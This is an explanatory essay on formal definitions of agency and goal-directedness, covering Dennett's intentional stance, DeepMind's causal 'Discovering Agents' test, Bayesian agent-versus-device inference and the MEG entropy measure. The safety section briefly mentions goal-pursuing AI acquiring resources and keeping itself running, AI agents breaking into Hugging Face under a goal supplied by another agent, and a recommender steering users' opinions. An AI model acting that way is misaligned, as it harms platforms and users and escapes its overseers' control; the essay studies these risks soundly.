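# Defining agency and goal-directedness from a system's causal structure

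## What a formal definition of an agent has to explain

An agent is a system that acts for the sake of outcomes. Economists use the word for firms and consumers, biologists for animals, and computer scientists for programs that choose actions to do well at some task. Most accounts of agency centre on goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour aims at particular outcomes. Usually a modeller decides which things are agents before calculating anything, but some researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to replace that decision with a test. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, defines agents as systems that would change their policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rival approach counts a system as an agent to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour well.

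Three cases show what either approach has to get right. A rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe as well as any plug would. A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and the room stays at about 20 degrees. A mouse crosses a floor and ends up with a piece of cheese.

The rock, the thermostat and the mouse all obey physics, and a detailed enough physical description would predict each of them without mentioning goals. Yet almost everyone would say that the mouse was after the cheese, almost nobody would say that the rock was after the pipe, and people disagree about the thermostat. Results alone can't separate these cases, because the rock would have fully succeeded if the pipe had been its goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a long-running dispute about such devices: some authors count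 even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that they only behave as if they were. People now have the same dispute about large language models.

### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work starts from the intentional stance, an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended at length in *True Believers* (1981). *True Believers* describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the predictor relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the predictor assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the predictor decides to treat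 the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, if a mouse has smelled cheese on the right and mice like cheese, we can predict that it will go right without examining its internal workings.

Dennett held that if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really is a believer, not just something it is convenient to treat as one. He thought being a believer consisted of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

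The obvious problem is that the intentional stance seems to apply to everything. Dennett's own example was the lectern in front of him. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. The same method works just as easily for the rock in the pipe. Dennett replied that the stance adds no predictive power in the lectern's case, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. In chess, however, the stance narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering, and often no other method is practical.

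Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make the same point in *Agents and Devices* by comparing the lengths of competing descriptions. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws explain it directly. A mechanical description of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

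*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a related test. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but the goal of getting food unifies them. In a simple thermostat, a single switch produces all the behaviour, so it is hard to see what saying that the thermostat wants something adds to a description of its wiring.

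This makes agency seem to depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer who understands the thermostat doesn't need to credit it with beliefs, and a clever enough being wouldn't need to credit humans with them either. Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett with the example of Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle. The question is whether humans would then be agents to one another but only mechanisms to the Martians.

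Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real regularity. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict every finger movement and every vibration of the vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and that regularity exists whether or not anyone uses it. In Dennett's account, people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

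Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more exact with an idea from information theory. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if the sender lists them one by one. If the picture consists of black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

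The appeal to real patterns handles the case of the Martians fairly well, but it does less to settle which real patterns amount to agency. On that question, the formal literature has mostly moved towards making the answer depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. McGregor and colleagues treat the stance as an optional perspective and show that, in their framework, every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the broadest version of the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a goal that assigns zero reward to everything is consistent with any behaviour.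 Ruling out such trivial goals requires a further principle, which somebody has to choose. They argue that a similar choice is needed to decide where a system's boundary lies, whether it is the source of its own actions and whether it adapts to its inputs.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems stronger than their argument supports. They show that an investigator must choose a frame before we can say whether a system is an agent, but not that all frames are equally good, and they leave the principles for choosing among them to future research. Once the investigator has chosen a frame, whether the system is an agent can be an ordinary fact, much as a train has a definite speed relative to the platform.

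### Two strategies

Dennett's account can be formalised in two quite different ways. One is the predictive strategy, in which an investigator takes a candidate goal, works out how something pursuing it would behave, and compares that with what the system does. Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes' rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy to measure how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

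The causal strategy builds on a different idea, Dennett's observation that one could unhook a simple thermostat from its boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, with no change inside the device. He then imagined giving the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Such swaps become harder as these additions accumulate, because the system increasingly responds to a changed environment by changing its own internal state.

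Kenton and colleagues build their definition on a sensitivity of this kind. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. As for the thermostat, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests wiring it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then chills the room, and the colder the room gets, the more cooling it calls for. (The formal verdict also depends on whether one counts the engineers who would have built it differently.)

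The two strategies need different evidence. For the predictive strategy, a record of what the system did can be enough, given a model of its surroundings. The causal strategy needs experiments, or at least trustworthy answers about how they would turn out, because it excludes the rock on principle. A rock in a pipe does just what a dedicated pipe-blocker would do there, so telling them apart requires knowing what each would do in a wider pipe.

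Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the causal definition and the entropy measure. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describes agents as systems that do things for reasons, and agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A human has more agency than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than any human does, but has far fewer options to choose from.

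### The mouse as a causal model

The mouse example is enough to introduce the basic tools that both strategies use. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability *p* = 0.75 of landing on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can't see the cheese before moving.

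Three variables describe the situation: *D* is the direction the mouse chooses, *X* is the square where it lands, and *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences, which here gives *D* → *X* → *U*. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, stating how its direct causes and chance produce it:

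- *X* = *D* if the mouse keeps its footing, and the opposite square if it slips.
- *U* = 1 if *X* is the square with the cheese, and 0 otherwise.

The randomness comes from two unobserved variables, one for the slip and one for the location of the cheese. The mouse's policy determines the equation for *D*. This mouse observes nothing, so its policy is a single probability of going right. The mouse that MacDermott and colleagues use for their measure observes where the cheese is, so its policy needs an entry for each location.

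An intervention sets a variable or replaces the rule that determines it. If we pick up the mouse and put it in the right-hand square, written do(*X* = right), its chance of cheese becomes 0.9 whatever it chose, because the arrow from *D* to *X* no longer has any effect. Seeing the mouse on the right, by contrast, is evidence that it chose to go there. Levine gives the standard example of smoke, which is evidence of fire when we see it but not when we make it with a smoke machine. A "soft" intervention replaces one rule with another, for example by gritting the ice so that *p* rises, or by usually putting the cheese on the left so that *q* falls to 0.1.

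*U* is the mouse's utility, which its choices are supposed to make large. Going right yields cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and going left yields it with probability 0.30. The first probability minus the second is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so right is better when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. With *q* at 0.1 and *p* unchanged, the mouse should go left.

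A mouse that has learned to go right for cheese will still go right if an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. If the cheese stays on the left for hundreds of trials, the mouse can learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on its policy from those made after. Their test relies on the early kind, because only those give the agent a chance to adapt, and it adds a "mechanism" variable for each rule that an experimenter might change.

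The last tool is the game graph, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance event, and assigns the decisions and utilities to agents. For the mouse, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is a chance event. A variable labelled as a decision has no fixed equation, so the agent is free to supply one, and the arrows into the variable show what the agent knows when it chooses. Researchers usually call a game graph with a single agent a causal influence diagram.

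The rock's size influences the flow of water through the pipe, so the causal graph is size → flow. A modeller can label the size a decision and a dry pipe a utility, and the rock then comes out as an optimal decision-maker. The mathematics is valid, but the modeller's labels are wrong.

### Why safety researchers want a definition

Well-known arguments for worrying about advanced AI assume that the AI is an agent. As Kenton and colleagues summarise them, a system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in conditions its designers never anticipated, and many different goals would give it reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. These arguments don't apply to a system that pursues no goals, so some researchers have called for AI that is deliberately designed not to be an agent, as MacDermott and colleagues note. Anyone who built such a system would need a way to check that it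 was not an agent.

A system's goals can differ from what its developers trained it to do. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores a system's actions with a numerical reward, but Levine points out that the trained system often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in a setting unlike its training. The goal doesn't always come from the operator either. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, hundreds of them took up a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had supplied. Levine wants definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure which ones an AI system has, if any.

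Incentive analysis is a more technical use. A researcher can use a causal influence diagram to find which variables a system has reason to influence, roughly by checking which ones lie on a path from its decision to its utility. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement of the work, presents this as a way to spot risks before training the agent. But if the diagram mislabels which variables are decisions or utilities, the analysis can miss those risks.

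This can happen in actor-critic learning, a standard design in which a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. Suppose a modeller labels only the critic's output as a decision and the accuracy of its estimates as the utility. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from decision to utility, so the analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence them, although in any practical sense it is trying to influence both. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 as a reason to distrust the whole method.

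Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the missing label. The actor also makes a decision, so the detailed diagram contains two agents with different utilities. The existing incentive concept covered only one agent, so it could not be applied to that diagram. A diagram with fewer variables and a single agent is also accurate, and applying the concept there correctly identifies the incentive to influence the state and the reward.

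## The causal definition: agents adapt when their actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agency by what a system would do if its actions had different effects, so a system can be an agent even if its surroundings never change. The definition also assumes that the system can learn of such a change, just as a firm must learn of its customers' new habits before it can respond to them. It doesn't require the system to be conscious, which is why *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a position paper that adopts the definition, calls this kind of agency "functional".

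### Adding the mechanisms

To turn the definition into a test, Kenton and colleagues give every object-level variable in a causal graph its own mechanism variable, marked with a tilde, which stands for the rule that produces it. In the mouse example, *D̃* is the mouse's policy, *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice (the probability *p*) and *Ũ* is the usual location of the cheese (the probability *q*). Each mechanism has an arrow to the variable it controls.

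Mechanised causal graphs allow arrows between mechanisms. This is unusual, because causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the law relating temperature to altitude is the same in flat and mountainous countries. The mouse violates this assumption because its rule for choosing a direction depends on where the cheese usually is. The mouse's mechanised causal graph therefore has arrows *X̃* → *D̃* and *Ũ* → *D̃*, which run in the opposite direction to *D* → *X* → *U*.

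Kenton and colleagues adapted this construction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023). In that framework, an intervention on a mechanism is a change that agents can take into account when choosing their policies, while an intervention on an object-level variable comes too late for them to do so. If the mouse crosses the ice repeatedly, moving the cheese in every round changes *Ũ*, whereas moving it in a single round changes only that round's outcome. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by watching many rounds after the learning has levelled off, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

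If the experimenter lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 in every round, the chance of winning the cheese by going right falls from 0.70 to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the mouse should now go left. If it adapts, that reveals the arrow *Ũ* → *D̃*. The experimenter can then return *q* to 0.9 and make the ice slippery enough that *p* falls to 0.25. Going right again wins only 30% of the time, so the mouse should head left, because it will probably slip to the right. If it does head left, that reveals *X̃* → *D̃*.

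Not every change is informative. If *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.6, right remains the better direction, so a mouse that ignores the change may still be excellent at seeking cheese.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the cheese, but it presumably wants the cheese and doesn't care which square it stands on. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with the idea of a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions:

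- *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism when *W* no longer affects anything downstream.
- *V*'s mechanism stops responding to *W*'s mechanism when *V* no longer affects anything downstream.

The experimenter cuts off a variable's effects by making everything the variable directly influences stop depending on it. The experimenter has to do this by changing the mechanisms, so that the agent can learn about the change.

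The cheese meets the first condition automatically, because nothing in the model is downstream of *U*. To check the second, the experimenter could move the mouse to a random square regardless of the direction it chose. The mouse would then have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved, so *Ũ* → *D̃* is terminal. To test position, the experimenter could hand out cheese with the same probability on either square. The iciness of the floor would no longer affect the mouse's chances of getting cheese, so the mouse would stop adapting to it. *X̃* → *D̃* therefore fails the first condition, and position is only a means to the cheese.

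The second condition excludes rules that change for no purpose. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a content recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not actual clicks. Everitt and others had proposed this design to remove the recommender's incentive to shift the user's opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions. This response has no downstream purpose, so the arrow isn't terminal, and the predictions don't count as a decision.

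The arrow still matters for safety because it completes a path from the way recommendations change people's opinions, through the predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. With that path in place, the recommender may be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way after all. An ordinary game graph is the same however the engineers built the user model, so it can't reveal the problem.

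### From experiments to agents

Algorithm 1 draws the mechanised graph from experimental results. For each ordered pair of variables *W* and *V*, it holds every other variable fixed, varies *W*, and draws an arrow from *W* to *V* if the distribution of *V* ever changes. It does this for both object-level variables and mechanisms, then applies the terminal-edge test to each arrow between mechanisms. Even the mouse model, with six variables, has 30 ordered pairs, and for each pair the algorithm may have to try every combination of values of the other four variables.

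Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge points out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance event. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, *Ũ* → *D̃*, so *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is a chance event. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

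Kenton and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the two algorithms together recover the true game graph of any system that satisfies five assumptions:

1. If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, every connected cluster contains the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, given that the others do the same.
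3. An agent that finds several policies equally good always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Terminal edges point only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

A simple proof shows that the algorithms never miss a decision. The experimenter sets up the path from a decision to a utility so that choosing 1 yields a utility of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0. An optimal agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, so that choosing 0 yields the higher utility, and the agent switches to 0. The algorithms record this switch as a terminal edge.

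The proof that the algorithms never mistake something else for a decision is much less impressive, because it just appeals to assumption 4. So the theorem shows that if a system is made up of ideal agents and chance events, experiments are enough to work out which agent makes each decision and what each agent wants. It doesn't show that whatever the algorithms pick out in an arbitrary system is an agent. The result is still worth knowing, because it means experiments can support the labels on a game graph.

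Algorithm 2 finds decisions under much weaker conditions. The model must include something that the agent values or uses as a means, and that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. These conditions allow false positives, however. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random and the mouse, now indifferent, still changes direction whenever the ice changes. The algorithms could then wrongly identify the mouse's position as something it values for its own sake. Assumption 3 rules out such unmotivated switches, but real animals and programs may well make them.

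The definition is also all-or-nothing. A single response under a single setting is enough for an arrow, so a system that hardly ever adapts can qualify as an agent just as much as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest grading adaptation instead, by how quickly and effectively a system responds to different interventions.

Kenton and colleagues regard assumption 1 as the most restrictive, and they use an assistance game to show what happens without it. In this game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human makes two decisions, the robot watches and makes two of its own, and both try to maximise the same utility. Since all four decisions connect to that utility, Algorithm 2 identifies one agent instead of two. The merged graph obscures the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants, which is the point of an assistance game, though one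 could defend treating a perfectly cooperative pair as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that a condition on what each agent remembers will eventually separate the two.

The algorithms can also miss an agent whose action affects its own utility only through other agents' reactions to its policy. A rich diner who tips after the meal and doesn't mind the expense is one example. Being known to reward good service can get the diner a better meal, but the tip itself comes too late to affect it. Algorithm 2 would classify the tip as a chance event.

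### Where the mechanisms come from

Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on incentive analysis, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the forum post where Kenton and colleagues presented the definition. He agreed that the test works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come divided that way. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a policy, and Carey asked whether a spinal reflex does. They would also have to decide which of the policy's causes represent the action's influence on the world, because a real action can't change the earlier policy that produced it. If an ant fights to save its queen, for example, they would have to decide how accurate its expectations about the battle must be to count. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and he thought the definition mainly shows how hard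 it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt replied that a repeated game supplies a natural division, and pointed to an appendix of the paper about a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Consider two rounds, with choices *X*₁ and *X*₂ and rewards *U*₁ and *U*₂. The policy in round 2 depends on which arm the program picked in round 1 and what it won. The derivation then takes two steps:

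- Leave *X*₁ and *U*₁ out of the graph. The machine's payout rule used to affect the second policy by way of the first reward, and that path now becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy.
- Merge the two policies into a single variable *X̃*, and the two payout rules into a single variable *Ũ*. To intervene on a merged variable is to set it in both rounds, and to observe it is to look at round 2.

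The result is a terminal edge *Ũ* → *X̃*, and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the choice of arm a decision and the reward a utility.

This answers Carey's worry about actions reaching back in time, because the backward-looking arrow is shorthand for learning from earlier rounds. It is less helpful for systems that don't operate in rounds. Roman Leventov, in another comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, pointed out that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, so an object-level variable can affect a mechanism directly. He also argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it controls. Everitt answered that the experiments need only be possible in principle, since their main value is to make informal arguments precise. That seems a fair defence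 of the definition, though it gives up much of what the word "discovering" suggests.

### Which variables to include

Even with the mechanisms settled, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if temperature had a different scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

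Leaving things out of a model can also hide an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Kenton expected that changing a model's level of detail would not change whether agency is present, even where it changes the number of agents and the labels. He had no result to support this.

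Abel and colleagues argue that relativity of this kind affects every part of agency. They start from a definition that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009, which has been influential in the philosophy of biology. It requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its own activity and to regulate that activity by norms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes a criticism McGregor made in 2016, that these conditions are hard to express mathematically. Abel and colleagues split the last condition in two, so that an agent must have a goal and must also adapt its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that each of the four conditions depends on a frame:

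- **Boundary.** Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy may differ accordingly.
- **Source of action.** Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' own finding that the answer depends on the variables in the model.
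- **Goal.** An investigator must choose a principle for excluding trivial goals, such as the broken thermostat's.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, which doesn't.

They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

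Drawing the boundary between agent and environment is especially awkward for the causal definition, because a modeller must already have a variable like "the direction the mouse chooses" before testing whether it is a decision. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a real agent, unlike someone playing a video game, is made of the same stuff as its environment and has no well-defined inputs and outputs. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models such an agent as an automaton running inside part of its environment. Karl Friston and others have tried to locate boundaries with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside of a system and the outside, such that anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. The main objection, made by Bruineberg,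 Dolega and colleagues in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, is that an investigator can find the blanket only after choosing what counts as inside. When Friston analysed a simulated primordial soup, for example, he first chose the eight most tightly coupled elements as the inside and then traced the blanket around them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that many such criticisms apply only to static blankets, not to boundaries that move.

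The causal definition's verdict depends on the modeller's choice of variables, but this doesn't defeat the definition, because experiments still limit which verdicts the modeller can reach. In a model containing the width of the pipe, the size of the rock and the flow of water, the rock's size is not a decision, because widening the pipe doesn't change it. Two investigators who agree on the variables and on how to intervene on them should get the same result. The three thermometer models are also consistent with one another. They all reflect the fact that somebody designed the thermometer to give correct readings, but they differ in how much of the design process they include.

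The more serious problem is that if the variables described the contents of fixed spots on the floor, no single variable would track the mouse as it moved, and a modeller would struggle to find the mouse among them. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that an agent might influence or value, and that the modeller knows how to measure and change. This advice is useful when the modeller already suspects that the mouse is an agent, but it doesn't help much with finding unsuspected agents.

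## Defining goal-directedness by how well goals predict behaviour

Unlike the causal definition, the predictive strategy doesn't require mechanism variables or experiments on them, but someone still has to decide where the system's boundary lies. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. The two main predictive accounts differ mostly in the alternative explanation that a goal-based one must outperform.

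### Agents and devices

For Orseau and colleagues, the rival is a mechanical rule. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it has seen and done so far to its next action. An "agent" has a goal, and at each step it takes one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. The observer doesn't know the rule, the goal or the error rate *ε*, and so averages over all the candidates. This produces a mixture of devices and a mixture of agents, and each mixture gives the recorded actions some probability, *M*<sub>d</sub> or *M*<sub>g</sub>. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

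P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>).

Suppose a system can move in four directions, and an observer has watched it make the same move five times in the same situation. The observer considers whether its goal is to reach a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon and a mistake for reaching any of the others.

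- **Device.** The observer has no idea at first what the device does in this situation, so the first move has probability 1/4. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, with probabilities 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. Multiplying the five numbers gives 1/56, or about 0.018.
- **Agent.** The observer treats every error rate as equally likely at first. For an agent that wants the red balloon, the five correct moves have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. For an agent that wants another balloon, five mistakes in a row also have probability 1/6, but each time the agent had to pick this mistake out of three, which brings in a factor of 1/243. The average over the four goals is 1/4 × 1/6 × (1 + 3/243), or about 0.042.

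The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 0.042 / (0.018 + 0.042), or about 0.70. After one move it would have been exactly 0.5.

The agent hypothesis predicts behaviour much better than the device hypothesis once the situation changes. Suppose the system now faces a wall, so a different move is the only best one for reaching the red balloon, and the system makes that move five times. The observer can reuse the goal inferred earlier, but has to learn the device's rule for this situation from scratch, which multiplies the likelihood of the device hypothesis by another factor of 1/56. The probability that the system is an agent rises to about 0.99.

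Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid of walls and coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> different deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method classified it as an agent. It did the same when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because a device would have had trouble reaching that balloon at all. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall, although the second could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. Random movement was hard to explain either way, and the method put the probability of "device" at 0.92.

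In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The original agent hypothesis explained this worse than the device hypothesis did. When the researchers revised the agent hypothesis to allow occasional changes of goal, it became the better explanation.

The experimenters could dictate the triangle's every move, so the method can identify a puppet as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly criticise the method for considering only actual behaviour, which means it may mistake accidental success, like the rock's, for agency. Their other criticism is that very simple behaviour can't be compressed. A mouse's single choice between left and right takes one bit to write down, and no description of a goal will be shorter.

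The criticism about simple behaviour doesn't seem very damaging, because Orseau and colleagues mean their probability to be relative to an observer. An observer who has seen one move has learned almost nothing about whether the system is an agent, so a probability of 0.5 is sensible. They can also reply to the rock example that anyone familiar with rocks can predict the rock's behaviour from a very short mechanical description, "it stays the same size", without needing a goal. But this reply only works when the accidental success has a simple mechanical description. Otherwise, we can't detect the accident by choosing the prior more carefully.

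The result depends heavily on the prior. If the observer in the worked case had considered 100 goals instead of four, and the move had been a mistake for 99 of them, the same five moves would have given only about a 12% probability that the system was an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss a more principled prior, which gives each rule or goal a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. But a planning program is also a device, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a planner to its goal. Since the planner has a fixed length, the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount. Penalising devices for the computing time they use avoids this, but the agent hypothesis has no such penalty for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty on the length of goals. This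 is a reasonable fix, but the factor of two has no mathematical justification.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the mechanical rival with random guessing, so they don't need a theory of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over chance that an investigator gets by predicting a policy *π* from a utility function *U*:

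MEG(*π*, *U*) = max<sub>*π′*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ ( log *π′*(*D* | Pa) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*. Pa stands for what the system observes when it makes a decision, *n* is the number of options, and E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what the system does under its actual policy. The model policies *π′* are predictions of how something pursuing *U* would behave. These predictions also depend on how skilfully it pursues *U*, so for each possible level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour.

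For a single decision, the model policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). The number *β* measures skill. When *β* is zero, every option is equally likely, and as *β* grows, the policies get closer to always choosing an option with the highest expected utility.

If the mouse sees where the cheese is and approaches it with probability 0.8, the best model policy also approaches it with probability 0.8. Its predictions have an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, whether they are good or bad.

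MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the investigator doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score across a class of candidate functions. The mouse has only three possible goals concerning the cheese: getting it, avoiding it and being indifferent to it.

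They also prove that if some intermediate variables carry all of a decision's influence on a later outcome, the system's MEG is at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Investigators can therefore find evidence of a goal for next week by measuring MEG for tomorrow's variables. But this also means MEG can't always distinguish means from ends, whereas the terminal edges in the causal definition are meant to.

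MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The program starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would. It receives 10 points in a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 everywhere else.

One experiment made a good policy progressively more random. Its score for the true reward was 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, and close to zero at higher rates. The best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find gave much higher scores at first, but these also fell, from 26.1 to about 0.1. The true reward predicted surprisingly little even at an error rate of 0.1, given that optimal policies in the other experiment scored between 17 and 38. This is probably because the model policies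 make mistakes less often when the mistakes lose more reward, while the actual policy was as likely to move towards the cliff by mistake as in any other direction.

The other experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and four. Optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues argue that scores fall because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well, although the score rose slightly between three squares and four. The best-fitting utility function the network found scored between 32 and 36 throughout, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. For the one-square goal, the network's score of 34.3 was lower than the true reward's 37.8. The search can evidently miss a good utility function, and MacDermott and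 colleagues warn that it guarantees only a lower bound.

These environments were tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues think the calculation may be intractable in large ones. The calculation also requires being able to run other policies in the system's environment. The score covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

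The choice of variables matters even more. If an investigator leaves out the variable a system is optimising, the system's score can be misleadingly low. If the investigator includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For example, a deterministic language model would count as maximally goal-directed towards producing the text it outputs.

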